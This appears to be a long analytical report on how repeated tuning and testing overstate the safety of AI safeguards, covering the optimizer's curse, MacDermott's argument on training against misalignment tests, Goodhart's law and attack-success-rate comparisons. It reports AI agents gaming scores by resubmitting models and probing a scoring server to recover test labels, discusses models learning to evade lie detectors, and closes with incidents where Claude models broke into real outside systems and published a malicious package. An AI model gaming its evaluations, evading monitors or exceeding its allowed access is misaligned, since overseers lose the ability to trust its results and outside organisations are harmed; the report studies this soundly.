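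If all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would overstate its method's quality by 2.6 standard errors, or about 8% of the gap. If their true quality varied with a standard deviation of 10% of the gap, the overstatement would be about 2%. Either overstatement is small compared with a gain of 96%, but it could make up between a tenth and nearly a third of a gain of 26%.

A second monitor read the transcripts after each run and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had submitted the same model again in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Because of the optimizer's curse, one extra submission raises the best score by about 0.56 standard errors on average, which is less than 2% of the gap in the example. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky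 re-run of a method that already worked well. No flagged method became a reported result.

Legitimate changes are still a problem, because each resubmission gives an agent another chance to score well by luck. No monitor would call it cheating to change one training setting and resubmit. The agents' proposals were often close variations on each other. On sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking 95% used one family of training methods. If near-identical methods fail on the same examples, the similarity that Mania and colleagues describe limits the overfitting. But each variant needed its own training run, which adds further differences.

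Chen and colleagues also write that an agent can't overfit a benchmark if it never sees the test examples. Hiding the examples makes overfitting much harder, but an agent can still overfit using only its scores.

### Better scores, same audit

The team tested how well the tuned score predicted behaviour in the audit. For two failures, they ranked all methods that improved the tuned score without damaging the model's general abilities. They audited four of these methods, from the bottom, a tenth of the way up, the middle and the top of the ranking, with 100 conversations each. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

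| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the gain came from moving up to the middle-ranked method. For prompt injection, this added 6.2 points, and going from there to the top-ranked method added 0.4. For deception, the small difference between the top and middle methods was within the noise. The worst deception method had a positive tuned score, but in the audit it was less safe than no training.

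Chen and colleagues give three possible reasons for the flattening. Further tuning may bring no improvement once a method satisfies the benchmarks it is tuned on. The small models may already be near the safest behaviour they can reach with half an hour of training. Or the audit score may still be improving steadily on a logarithmic scale, which would look flat on an ordinary one. A fourth possibility is that the methods in the top half differ so little in quality that noise determines much of their order. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two failures are too few to separate these explanations. Still, the leaderboard gives the winners a lead over the middle methods that barely appears in the audit.

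### Winners on the edge of a limit

The agents also had to respect limits, which affected which methods won. In a separate, larger run, twelve agents spent a week tuning a model with 72 billion parameters. The score came from the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an independent check. Each submission went through 548 conversations. Because a model can easily look safe by refusing everything, a grader also rated each conversation for needless refusals, from 1 (none) to 10. The untrained model averaged 1.002, and a submission failed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.005, the upper end of the untrained model's interval.

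The winner averaged 1.015, and its interval started at 1.004, so it passed by 0.001. Raising the rating of one conversation by one step would have moved the average by nearly 0.002. All twelve submissions that scored higher had failed this check, and some had also failed others. In a similar run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the winner also passed narrowly, with an interval that started at the limit to three decimal places.

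This is expected when higher scores tend to come with more needless refusals. The best-scoring method that passes will usually be near the limit on needless refusals, and methods near the limit are more likely to pass if noise makes their measured rate too low. The winner's true rate is therefore probably a little higher than its measured rate. Chen and colleagues note that the verdict on the 72-billion-parameter winner is subject to real measurement noise.

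The main experiment's check on general abilities had a similar weakness. It rejected a method only if the trained model scored below the untrained model and their error bars did not overlap. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the reported method scored lower than the untrained model for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop passed the check, but ten drops out of ten are very unlikely to be chance. A developer who requires only "no significant loss" on a small test therefore allows a large loss, and a long search is likely to select a method with such a loss.

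### The weak-supervision study

Four months earlier, some of the same people had let agents tune with fewer precautions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it matches a model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

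The agents worked in a loop similar to safeguard tuning, though their task was not a safeguard. They proposed a method, got a score and tried again, and could request scores as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues admit that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used for tuning. In the extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the best-scoring one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, because it was measured on data the agents had tuned against.

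Some agents went further and worked out test labels from their scores. An agent would submit its predictions, change its answer on one example, and submit again to see whether the score rose. It repeated this for the five examples it was least sure of. This is a small version of the reconstruction attack that the theorists had used to prove their limits, and none of the researchers had predicted it. They say that capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same methods.

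In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers applied the agents' best method to new datasets in mathematics and coding, where they could adjust its settings but not its design. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. According to the technical account by Wen and colleagues, this method had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the production test is not direct evidence about the winning method, which scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic's own summary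 also calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

The failure on production data is also weak evidence about reuse. Wen and colleagues attribute it to the stronger model's initial preferences, which were too faint on that data for the method to build on, and they had tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and data on which the agents found them. This fits the single-benchmark results better than it fits a lucky score.

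### Which reassuring conditions hold for safeguards

Reusing ImageNet's test set caused little overfitting, partly because the test set was huge and errors were common. A typical safety test is smaller, and its failures are rarer. The table compares the two for a search over 150 equally good configurations, where chance inflates the best score the most.

| | ImageNet | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
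| Test examples | 50,000 | 500 |
| True error or failure rate | 20% | 2% |
| Standard error of one score | 0.18 points | 0.63 points |
| Best of 150 looks too good by | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| As a share of the true rate | 2% | 71% |

The difference in the last row matters most. Half a point of luck is negligible in a 20% error rate but makes up a quarter of a 2% failure rate. The safety test is also small enough that handling five more prompts correctly lowers the failure rate from 2% to 1%, while a one-point gain on ImageNet requires getting 500 more images right.

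Safeguard tests don't have the many classes that help limit overfitting, because a safeguard either handles a prompt or fails on it. Similarity between candidates probably does limit overfitting, since most candidates in a round of tuning share the same model and many of the same failures.

Hard pass marks remove another protection. On ImageNet, the ranking of the models mattered, and it held even though the scores fell. When a safeguard has to meet a 1% pass mark, the score itself must be accurate. The pass mark also gives developers a reason to pursue tiny gains, since a single prompt can decide whether they may release.

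*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrained a model to get its failure rate below 5%, choosing its settings over 30 rounds with a validation set. On sycophancy, the tuned model failed on 5.3% of a separate set of prompts, which included kinds the agent had not used in training. That set probably held only about 110 harmful prompts, so 5.3% is about six failures, with a standard error of two points. The figure is too noisy to show whether 30 rounds of selection had inflated the validation score. On an outside sycophancy benchmark, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, a real improvement but still far above 5%. The two tests may define sycophancy differently, but here again the difference between kinds of prompt looks much larger than anything that reusing the validation set could have added.

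An automated search can make as many attempts in two days as a human team makes in a year, but the score gained by luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. The bigger change is in how the searcher uses the feedback. Human researchers rarely try to recover test labels from a scoring server, but Wen's agents did so without being told to.

Those agents submitted lists of predictions, so they could easily change one answer and watch the score. In the August study, the agents had to submit a whole trained model and received only total scores, so it was much harder to measure the effect of any single prompt. Most safeguard tuning resembles the August study, unless the developer can add blocklists or read the failed prompts.

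## Whether the number of failed attempts matters once a safeguard passes

This report has so far treated a pass after a hundred attempts as weaker evidence than a pass after one. The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued in a March 2025 blog post that the difference depends on how the developer uses the failures. If the developer discards each failed model and starts afresh, then in his example a pass means as much after fifty rejections as after none. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, the pass may mean nothing.

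MacDermott was writing about tests for misalignment, where an AI has goals its developers didn't intend. For a safeguard, "aligned" can stand for a true failure rate below some limit, and "misaligned" for a rate above it.

### Rejecting failures or training them away

The argument starts from three assumptions:

1. The developer has a list of training ideas, and an idea picked at random produces a misaligned model 90% of the time.
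2. The test passes 90% of the aligned models that the list produces and fails 90% of the misaligned ones.
3. The test is easy to get around. Every misaligned model that fails has almost the same internal parameters as some misaligned model that passes, and every aligned model that fails is similarly close to an aligned one that passes.

Suppose the developer saves the test for the end of training, discards any model that fails and trains another from a new idea. Out of a hundred ideas, ten would give an aligned model, and nine of those would pass. The other ninety would give a misaligned model, and nine of those would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

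The number of rejected models doesn't change the odds that a passing model is aligned. Each attempt fails with probability 82%, so the chance of j failures followed by an aligned model that passes is 0.82ʲ × 0.09. The chance of j failures followed by a misaligned model that passes is the same for any j.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. By the third assumption, a small change is enough to make each failing model pass without changing its goals. All hundred ideas then produce passing models, but only ten of those models are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is back at 10%. MacDermott concedes that this half of the argument isn't strictly mathematical, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

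He compares the two uses of a test to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a phrase into French, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

Ordinary tuning lies between the two. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually let earlier scores guide the next attempt and aim for the highest score they can get, not just one above a threshold. He thinks tuning still involves a lot of random trial and error, and that this is why people overfit their validation data much less than their training data.

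### Two questions about the same search

This is consistent with the union bound, which allows for more misleading results with every attempt. The bound limits how often a search ends in a bad release, counting all the searches that developers start, while MacDermott asks how often a released model is bad.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that the search releases a misaligned model | Chance that a released model is misaligned | Chance that the search releases a misaligned model if none of the ideas work |
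|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| 20 | 49% | 50% | 88% |

Making more attempts raises the chance of a bad release (second column), because most short searches end with no release. It raises the chance of a good release at the same rate, so the third column stays the same.

The union bound limits the last column to 10%, 50% and 200%. These limits are loose, but they hold even if the developer has no idea how many of the training ideas work. The 50% depends on knowing that one idea in ten works.

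### Dawid's selection paradox

Statisticians have argued over the same point for decades. A. P. Dawid's *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994) gives the example of an agricultural trial in which researchers pick the crop variety with the highest average yield and estimate its true yield. A classical statistician adjusts for having picked the highest. A Bayesian combines the data with a prior, a belief about the yields held before the trial, and gets the same answer for that variety as if the researchers had planned to study it all along. This is because the Bayesian answer already takes all the data into account, and picking a variety adds no data.

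Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, works through the case with drugs in place of crops. Suppose the drugs' true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds an error with variance σ². The best estimate of a drug's true effect is then its measured effect divided by 1 + σ². This estimate doesn't depend on the number of drugs or their average. Senn simulated groups of ten drugs with σ² equal to 4. The best-scoring drug in a group had a higher measured effect than one picked at random, but in both cases the true effect rose by about 0.2 for each unit of measured effect, as the formula predicts.

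The same shrinkage applied to the optimizer's curse, where the number of candidates mattered only because a longer search turns up more extreme scores. For someone who knows the average and spread of the candidates, the configuration that scored 4.0% in that example has an expected true rate of about 5.8%, whether it was the best of a hundred or the only one the developer tested.

In a later guest post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) points out that anyone who specifies an exact bell curve for the true effects is claiming as much knowledge as thousands of treatments measured on enormous samples would provide. The results of nine other treatments in the same experiment add almost nothing to that knowledge. When he drew true effects at random from such a curve, even a thousand of them gave only a fair picture of its shape.

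Dawid himself warned in a comment on that post that when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data, especially by picking the best, the answer can become far more sensitive to the prior. A convenient standard prior may then produce conclusions "you simply should not believe".

### When the base rate is unknown

MacDermott's 10% is a prior of this kind. A developer who is unsure of that figure learns something from each failure. Suppose the developer thinks the share of ideas that work is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. An attempt passes with probability 18% if the share is 10% and 10.8% if it is 1%, so a run of failures is evidence for the 1% share.

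| Failures before the pass | Belief, just before the pass, that 10% of ideas work | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 34% |
| 5 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 16% | 18% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 9% |

Twenty failures before a pass roughly halve the chance that the safeguard works, even though the test is as good as before and every attempt is a new draw. That chance can't fall below 8.3%, its value if the developer is certain that only 1% of ideas work. If the pessimistic possibility is instead that no ideas work, the chance has no such minimum and drops from 32% after no failures to 11% after twenty.

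A commenter on MacDermott's post thought this uncertainty was the realistic case, since alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only if some but not all of the ideas work. Another forum member added that the ideas on a developer's list usually come from the same few people, who read the same papers and may share the same misconceptions. Each failure should therefore make the developer less confident in the remaining ideas.

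In Senn's paper, drugs can come in families, such as variants of one compound, and each family's average effect is itself uncertain. Suppose σ² is 1/2, the best drug in a family has a measured effect of 3, and the others average 1. Without families, the estimate of the best drug's true effect would be 2. If all members of a family have the same true effect, the estimate is 1.6 with one other drug in the family and about 1.0 with ninety-nine others.

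But the other results don't always pull the estimate down. If the members differ widely, the estimate for a family of a hundred is about 2.2. The other drugs average 1, which is better than the 0 expected beforehand and suggests that the whole family is good. For a safeguard, it therefore helps to know how badly the rejected configurations failed as well as how many there were, because near misses are a much better sign than severe failures.

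### Repairing a failed model

MacDermott's calculation requires each attempt to be a new draw from the list, but most developers repair at least some of their failures instead. In his example, 82 of a hundred ideas produce models that fail the test, and 81 of those models are misaligned. If the developer adjusts some of the 82 until they pass, without changing whether they are aligned, at most one of the repaired models will be aligned.

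| Share of failed models adjusted until they pass | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 17.1 | 35% |
| 25% | 9.25 | 29.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| All | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The last row is equivalent to training against the test, which is large-scale repair. The other rows mix adjusted failures with models that passed without adjustment. Someone who knows that a model is an adjusted failure should give it a chance of only 1 in 82.

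Real repairs sometimes fix the fault. If a developer's repairs fix one model for every three whose faults they only hide, a repaired model that passes is aligned about a quarter of the time. The test's 90% accuracy has almost no bearing on that figure, because it was measured on models that nobody had yet adjusted to pass the test. The figure depends on how often repairs fix the fault, which the retest can't measure. For example, the blocklist and the retrained safeguard both had zero failures on the same 500 prompts.

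Choosing a threshold from a fixed grid is close to drawing from a list, while rewriting the training data after reading the failed prompts is a form of repair. The automated researchers run by Chen and colleagues fall in between, because each method started from the untrained model but the agents picked their methods after seeing earlier scores. A developer can also respond to a failed test by finding the cause of the fault and changing the training process to remove it. This creates some pressure toward models that hide the fault, though probably less than a penalty applied at every training step would.

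### Testing the same model again

Retesting a model after a repair that changes nothing important amounts to testing the same model twice. Senn describes an equivalent case for drugs, in which someone takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports the highest group average. Even a Bayesian with a perfect prior has to allow for the selection, because the other nine groups are measurements of the same treatment.

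If the test's errors in MacDermott's example are random, each retest gives an independent result. A model that fails once and then passes then has a 10% chance of being aligned, because the two results cancel and leave the base rate. A model that fails twice and then passes has about a 1.2% chance. If the developer reports only the pass, readers who assume the model is new will put that chance at 50%.

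The test may instead make the same mistake about a model every time. A misaligned model that passes once will then pass again, so a second pass adds no evidence. If errors were random, a second pass would raise the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to 90%, but with fixed errors it stays at 50%. Safeguard tests probably have a good deal of fixed error, since the prompts and the grader are usually the same on each run.

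The mistake can also affect every model on the list. Suppose there is an even chance that the test measures something unrelated to alignment, such as how the answers are worded, in which case it passes one in ten models whether or not they are aligned. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 36% chance of being aligned. If the pass comes after twenty failures, the chance is 19%, because a long run of failures is more likely if the test is useless.

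Failures are reassuring if the worry is instead that the test is too lenient. Suppose it might pass half of all misaligned models. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 25% chance of being aligned, and one that passes after five failures has a 45% chance, because a lenient test would rarely reject five models in a row. So the number of failures has no fixed meaning, and a developer has to say what else the failures might indicate.

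### Few good models and a weak test

MacDermott expected readers to object that fewer than one in ten models are aligned and that real tests are worse than his, and he accepted the point. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

He suggested combining several independent tests. Three tests as good as the one in his example would raise a 1% chance to 88%, but only about one model in 120 would pass all three. The calculation also doesn't hold if the tests share a blind spot, a weakness Millidge conceded in his own calculation about multiple defences.

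MacDermott mainly argued that a developer who detects misalignment can reject the model and try another idea, rather than having to either stop developing AI or train against the detector. This option is worth having if good ideas aren't too rare.

### Measures that may be better used in training

In a reply on the same forum, another member disputed MacDermott's advice to keep a misalignment detector out of training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after it passes are the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training on a measure usually makes it a worse test, which lowers the multiplier. But it may also produce more aligned models, which raises the starting odds, and only the product matters.

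Suppose that training on a measure raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, but reduces the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned from 9 to 1.5. A model that passes is then aligned 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the developer had not trained on the measure. If training raises the share only to 20%, a model that passes is aligned 27% of the time, and the developer would have done better not to train on the measure. The example doesn't show which case is more likely, and nobody has measured the share or the multiplier for a large AI system.

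Holding a measure back also uses up training runs. With an 18% pass rate, a company that can afford three runs has a 55% chance of ending up with no model that passes, and it may be tempted to release one that failed. According to the reply, a company might accept discarding several runs at ten billion dollars each, but not at a hundred billion. It recommends using the test on throwaway runs to find out which training ideas are bad, instead of waiting for a lucky pass. Some measures may also work better early in training, while the model is still too weak to fake them.

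Alignment researchers have a similar dispute about monitors, such as lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that all training pushes a model towards some stand-in for the behaviour developers want. Most people accept this for a model's answers but object to it for its written reasoning or its internals. Nanda thinks where to draw the line is an empirical question. He thinks the strongest argument against training on internals is the hope of keeping them as a test set, but he doubts that current detectors are reliable enough to be worth protecting. He is more worried by methods that retrain the detector about every hundred steps, since they may teach the model to store information in a form that no detector can read. If the detector stays fixed, researchers can probably train a new one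 afterwards.

One commenter replied that the important thing is to keep some detector out of training. If a developer trains against a model's internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the model may have learned to hide it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector could produce honest or evasive models, depending partly on the detector's accuracy and on how far training let the model drift from its starting point.

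A developer who doesn't trust any prior can still make the failed attempts irrelevant by running a test that had no influence on the choice of model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, work out how large such a test must be when it has to cover new requirements as well as new prompts. They treat the training requirements as a sample from a larger population, in which each requirement has its own kind of example, measure of failure and limit. They score each violation by the square of the amount over the limit, and define a gap between how badly the model breaks requirements across the population and how badly it breaks the training ones.

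The developer fixes the model, then draws new requirements from the population and fresh examples for all of them. With the simpler of two methods, measuring the gap to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples. The guarantee holds however the developer found the model, and it needs no prior. But it covers only one model, which the developer must choose before the test.

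## Errors that a larger test does not remove

Even an unlimited number of test prompts would not remove the error caused by the mismatch between the test and real use. This error differs from one configuration to the next, so a developer choosing between configurations can select for it by accident, although it has nothing to do with lucky results on particular prompts.

Suppose a test covers only one kind of prompt, which makes up 80% of harmful attempts in real use, and two configurations both fail on 10% of all attempts. Configuration A fails on 8% of the tested kind and 18% of the rest. Configuration B fails on 10.5% of the tested kind and 8% of the rest. Even with an unlimited number of test prompts, A would look 2.5 points better than B, although they fail equally often in real use.

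### The optimizer's curse without sampling noise

Take the true failure rate to be the rate in real use, and let τ be the standard deviation of the mismatch error across configurations. With n test prompts, sampling error has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is p(1 − p). If the two errors are independent, the error variance in the overstatement formula becomes

e² = τ² + σ²/n

and the expected overstatement for the best of k configurations is

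m(k) × (τ² + σ²/n) / √(s² + τ² + σ²/n)

where s is still the spread in true quality. A larger test shrinks σ²/n but leaves τ² as it was.

In the earlier example, a developer chose among a hundred configurations with an average failure rate of 10% and a spread of 2 points. Suppose τ is also 2 points, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Test | Measured rate of the chosen configuration | True rate of the chosen configuration |
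|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts of one kind | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| 2,000 prompts of one kind | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Unlimited prompts of one kind | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 500 prompts, 125 of each of four kinds | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| 2,000 prompts, 500 of each of four kinds | 4.1% | 5.7% |

Without mismatch error, the same search on 500 prompts gave a measured rate of 4.0% and a true rate of 5.8%. Mismatch error therefore improves the chosen safeguard's measured rate while worsening its true rate. Testing on unlimited prompts of the same kind barely helps, because mismatch already accounted for more than two-thirds of the error variance.

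A fresh test of the same kind doesn't help much either. On 500 new prompts, the configuration with a measured failure rate of 2.2% would fail about 3.6% of the time on average. The 1.4-point difference is the part of the overstatement that came from sampling, and the new test would not detect the other 3.2 points.

Shrinkage has the same limit if the developer has only one kind of test. Developers usually estimate s by subtracting the sampling noise from the spread in the scores. But τ and s both produce stable differences between configurations, so this estimate would include τ. The developer would put the spread in quality at 2.8 points instead of 2 and correct the 2.2% to 3.6%, the same figure the fresh test gave.

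The table also assumes that mismatch errors average zero. If real attempts are harder than the test prompts for every configuration, the pass rate overstates robustness by that additional difference.

### Why different kinds of test help

Averaging scores from J kinds of test reduces τ² to τ²/J if the mismatch errors are independent. That is why 500 prompts spread over four kinds lead to a better choice, and a more accurate score, than unlimited prompts of one kind. It also fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that tuning on several benchmarks at once prevented most of the overfitting they saw when tuning on one.

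These errors may not be independent, though, because all four sets of prompts may come from the same team, use the same language and go to the same automated grader. If the mismatch errors on any two sets have a correlation of 0.5, the developer with 500 prompts of four kinds would see 2.8% when the true rate is 6.5%, which is no better than unlimited prompts of one kind. Adding more sets cannot reduce the error variance below the part that they all share. A test in another language, or with a different grader, is therefore more useful than another few hundred prompts in the same style.

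### The forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen when someone optimizes a measure M instead of the goal G.

In the regressional form, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. The calculation above is an example of this form, with both mismatch and sampling as the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form to beat because Bayesian reasoning handles it, which is true for a developer who knows τ.

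In the extremal form, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Among safeguards that fail on 5% to 15% of test prompts, a lower score may reliably mean a better safeguard. But a configuration that scores zero may do so for a different reason, such as refusing almost everything that looks like the test. *Embedded Agency* points out that this form is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

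The causal form arises when someone acts on the measure without acting on the goal. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises the marks on two tests, and the marks then become a worse measure of what the students know. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case in language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, so a model that learns to score answers may come to reward length. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a safeguard team could raise its pass rate by training a model to apologize before answering harmful requests, if the grader counts apologies as refusals. The blocklist of ten failed prompts is a cruder version, since it changes almost nothing except the score.

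The adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals. Attackers who learn which attacks a developer tests for can switch to others, and the test then measures attacks they no longer use. The agent could also be the AI system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the measure on purpose, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

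### When a longer search makes the safeguard worse

The calculation with τ uses normal distributions, in which extreme mismatch errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model, M equal to G plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the error is normal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than G's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores.

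An example shows how this could happen with safeguards. Suppose that one configuration in fifty reacts to the format of the test prompts, so it blocks all of them but fails on 30% of attempts in real use. The other configurations are like those in the table, and the test has 500 prompts of one kind. If the developer picks one configuration at random, it fails on 10.4% of attempts on average. The best-scoring of ten fails on about 12%, and the best-scoring of a hundred on about 27%, because a hundred configurations will include at least one of the odd ones 87% of the time, and it will nearly always get the best score.

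With bell curves, more searching never made the chosen safeguard worse on average. Here, more searching more than doubles its failure rate, while the developer sees only the improving score. Nobody knows how common such configurations are in practice, but if they made up one in fifty, they would be hard to notice in a small sample.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. *Goodhart's Curse* explains that an optimizer neutrally pursuing a measure will seek out the places where the measure is too favourable, even without any intention to exploit them.

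A search favours configurations for which the test is the poorest guide to real use, just as it favours those with noisier tests. A filter built around the wording of particular prompts can have a far larger mismatch error, in either direction, than a model retrained on a general principle. If a developer's list includes many such filters, one of them will probably have the best score.

*Goodhart's Curse* also points out that the Bayesian correction depends on a prior and on estimates of how noisy each option is, and that a wide enough search will find the options for which those are wrong. But according to the entry, nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse occurs.

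### Average failure rates and persistent attackers

Even an exact failure rate answers only one question about a safeguard, which is how often it fails on an average attempt. A user who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 fresh prompts without a failure to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. With 500 such prompts, the bound is 0.6%, and at that rate a user has an even chance of getting through within about 115 attempts.

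Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate a persistent user's chance of success. Suppose the average pass rate is 99%. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a user who repeats a request 392 times has a 98% chance of success. If instead one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, repeating a random request succeeds only 1% of the time, however long the user persists. But a user who changes the request after each refusal and learns from the replies may have a much higher chance of success than independent attempts would give.

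Defences that their developers reported as near-perfect have failed under later, stronger testing. Such failures are to be expected because a successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but even a thousand failed attacks show only that those testers could not break it with the time and skill they had. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on an AI system's capabilities but not upper bounds.

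### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often report a safeguard's result as a comparison, for example that attacks succeeded 40% of the time before an update and 5% afterwards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer, so it is the safeguard's failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of a probability. A threat model has to define that probability by specifying what counts as a harmful answer, which population the requests come from, and the attacker's constraints and resources. Two rates can then be compared fairly if the probabilities behind them are worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and if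 each rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

They compare a failure of coherence to a medical trial that measures survival after two years on a new treatment against survival after three years on the old one. They found the same fault in a published comparison of two attack methods on one model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 31% figure came from a single response to each request. For the 89% figure, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged only that one. The 58-point difference therefore reflects the number of tries as well as the strength of the methods.

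Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of that study with 100 harmful requests on two open models, varying the settings that control how random the answers are. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 20% at almost every setting. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. So two configurations of a safeguard can have the same pass rate on single attempts and differ widely in how often they fail under repeated attempts, and a developer who tunes against single attempts won't see that difference. Many elaborate attacks in the published comparisons also did worse than simply repeating the request.

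Grading errors can spoil a comparison even if the probabilities match. If a is the true success rate of attacks, an automated grader will on average report

(true-positive rate) × a + (false-positive rate) × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so it reports attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

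At low failure rates, the same problem can determine which configuration is released. Suppose two configurations both fail on 2% of prompts. The grader catches 80% of the first configuration's failures and wrongly flags 1% of its safe answers, giving a measured failure rate of about 2.6%. The second configuration's answers are vaguer, and the grader catches half of its failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of its safe answers, giving a measured rate of about 1.5%. Testing more prompts would confirm the 1.1-point difference but would not show that it comes from the grader. A developer with a hundred configurations will tend to keep one whose answers are graded leniently, so uneven grading is one source of τ.

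Grader errors are uneven across models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often marked a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend that researchers report the grader's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. A safeguard developer could do the equivalent by checking the grader again on the winning configuration.

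The prompts can be invalid too. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten prompts about political activities clearly asks for something that breaks OpenAI's policy. A safeguard that answers the other nine will look unsafe. If a developer tunes against such prompts, the measured failure rate will fall as the safeguard learns to refuse harmless questions.

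### Four incidents that an audit did not predict

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is an unusually detailed account of a test suite that had missed a whole kind of situation. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to outside organizations' real systems. The company had disclosed three of them on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

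All four incidents happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a practice target and find hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is standard in such exercises, they ran without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so the incidents mostly tested how training had shaped the models' behaviour.

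In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

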